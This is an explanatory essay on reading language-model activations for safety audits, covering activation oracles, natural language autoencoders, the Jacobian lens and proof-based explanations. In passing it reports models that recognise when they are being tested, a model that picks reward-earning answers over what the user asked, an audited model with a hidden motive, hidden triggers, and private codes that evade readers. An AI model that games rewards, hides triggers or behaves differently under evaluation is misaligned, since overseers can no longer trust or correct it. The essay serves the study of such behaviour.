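The main objection is that an activation-reading model, or oracle, may recover the text from the activations and then do its own reasoning about it, which researchers call text inversion. If a user mentions night shifts on a hospital ward, the oracle might answer that the user is a nurse. The subject model may have drawn that conclusion, or its activations may contain only the night shifts and the hospital, and the oracle may have added the rest. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, because an oracle that guesses well from recovered text can match one that reads what the subject model inferred.

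One control is to put the secret in the model's weights and keep it out of the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced the test with invented people, in which a prompt containing only the name "Maria Silva" gives no clue that she likes pizza. In that study, LatentQA systems did only slightly better than chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Karvonen's oracles did better in a new version of the test, which is evidence that they read something beyond the text. The oracles were trained on the models before anyone added the secrets, so they couldn't have learned the answers in training.

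The audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 lacks this last safeguard. Fraser-Taliente's team started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights already contained the invented research. The descriptions may therefore come partly from the verbaliser's own weights. This may not matter to an auditor, since anyone who has the model can copy it. But it means the 12% to 15% figure is weaker evidence that the motive was present in the activations.

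Another control changes the activation while keeping the prompt fixed. Fraser-Taliente's team used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. Steering the model towards recognising tests made these signs more frequent in the NLA's output on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away made them less frequent. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a related check for its own method, swapping in a different activation while keeping the list of possible answers fixed, to see whether the ranking changes.

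Researchers can also check whether the subject model would have revealed the information if asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts each question, such as what an essay author's native language is, to Qwen3-8B in 32 different wordings. A piece of information is a good test of hidden knowledge only if none of the wordings gets the model to state it.

These controls don't show that every sentence in a description is true. NLAs often invent details. Given a text about Korean royal records, one named a king who doesn't appear in it. Claims about the general subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but there is no such reference for claims about the model's reasoning.

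Good reconstruction doesn't solve this, because a false statement can still help the reconstructor. If the verbaliser mentions the same king whenever a text concerns that dynasty, the reconstructor can learn what the name stands for and recover the right activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the model that wrote the descriptions.

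In an artificial setting where every fact was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that the two models consistently developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Fraser-Taliente's team looked for codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it can't depend much on hidden patterns in the wording. But this test wouldn't catch the misused king, because his name survives translation.

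Interventions give better evidence. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. The edit never mentioned odd numbers as the answer to give, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

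Huang's concept decoder allows a different check. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but in about half of cases the decoder mentioned legal liability. The researchers looked at the active concepts and found one about legal or formal contexts in 48 of 50 cases. That concept's description also covers full stops and references to the future, so this would be stronger evidence if the concept were rare on ordinary requests. The researchers also still needed labels for this check, in the form of automated descriptions of all 32,768 concepts.

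### The words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read an activation without a second language model. The method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer:

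$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

The readout ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation disposes the model to output it, now or later. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" ranks high, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

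Only a few dozen of these word directions are strongly active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but their influence is disproportionately large. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part made of word directions, about 6% to 7% of its variation, and the rest. They then made equal-sized changes to each part to try to change which item the model said it had in mind. Changing the word-direction part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changing the rest.

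Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory of human consciousness, in which a small shared store makes information available to many specialised processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences. The finding suggests that much of what a model can report, or reason about flexibly, passes through a small part of its activity that people can read directly. Someone studying that kind of reasoning may need only a few dozen words per token, produced without an explainer, instead of 30 million labels.

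But the method doesn't read the whole state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the most active word directions, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anyone relying on the readout would have wrongly expected it to continue in French.

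This limit matters for safety because a harmful habit that training had made automatic might never appear among the words. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the method sufficient for monitoring. It can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate. Activation-reading models can write whole sentences, but they may miss similar things. Fraser-Taliente's team gives the example of a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't put into words.

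### Explanations judged by a formula

An explanation that nobody has to read can be as long and strange as it needs to be, if there is another way to judge it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used mathematical proof to judge explanations. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list, then proved a lower bound on each model's accuracy.

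The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, lists. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. If the model attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, a few calculations on its weights can cover many lists at once. A mistaken account of the mechanism can lead to a weak guarantee or none at all, but not a false one.

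An explanation therefore gets two scores, the length of the proof and how close the accuracy it guarantees comes to the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. At least in these models, the scores tracked understanding: shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave better guarantees.

The difficulty is that a proof has to assume the worst about the part of the weights with no apparent pattern. Suppose 20 leftover terms can each shift the model's decision by 0.1 in either direction. In the worst case, they shift it by 2. If the right answer leads by 1, the proof can't rule out a mistake, even if mistakes almost never happen. In a model with many layers, these worst-case errors build up until the guarantee is useless.

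The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this by giving up certainty. A heuristic explanation, as developed in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), treats quantities as unrelated unless it contains a reason to think otherwise, so it gives an estimate that a further argument can overturn. If the signs of the 20 terms are independent, their total is typically about $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$, and the right answer usually wins.

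This could help with behaviour too rare for testing to find. Suppose a model does something disastrous only when two conditions hold, and each holds on one input in 100,000. If they are independent, both hold on one input in 10 billion, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss the problem. Someone who understood the two conditions could still calculate the risk. If a better explanation showed that the conditions share a cause, the estimate could rise to as much as one in 100,000.

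*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities in small transformers. Methods that extrapolated from the models' activations, which were closer to ARC's idea, beat random sampling. But they did worse than a form of testing that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

### What still needs a machine

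The two approaches have been applied to models of very different sizes. Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover single-layer transformers.

Neither approach needs a label for every feature, so both weaken the argument that understanding a large model requires labelling them all. They don't remove the need for automated explainers, though. A model that reads activations is one, and it raises the same problem of trust as the models that write labels. It also produces more text than people can read. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens, or roughly 250 hours of reading. To measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and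 had another language model grade the descriptions.

People devised the proof strategies for the one-layer models. A model with billions of parameters would need far longer explanations, which ARC hopes a program can find, much as training finds a model's weights. The Jacobian lens is a partial exception, because a fixed calculation produces words that a person can read, but it covers only a small part of the model's activity. This evidence counts against the need for automated feature labels but leaves the broader case for automation largely intact.
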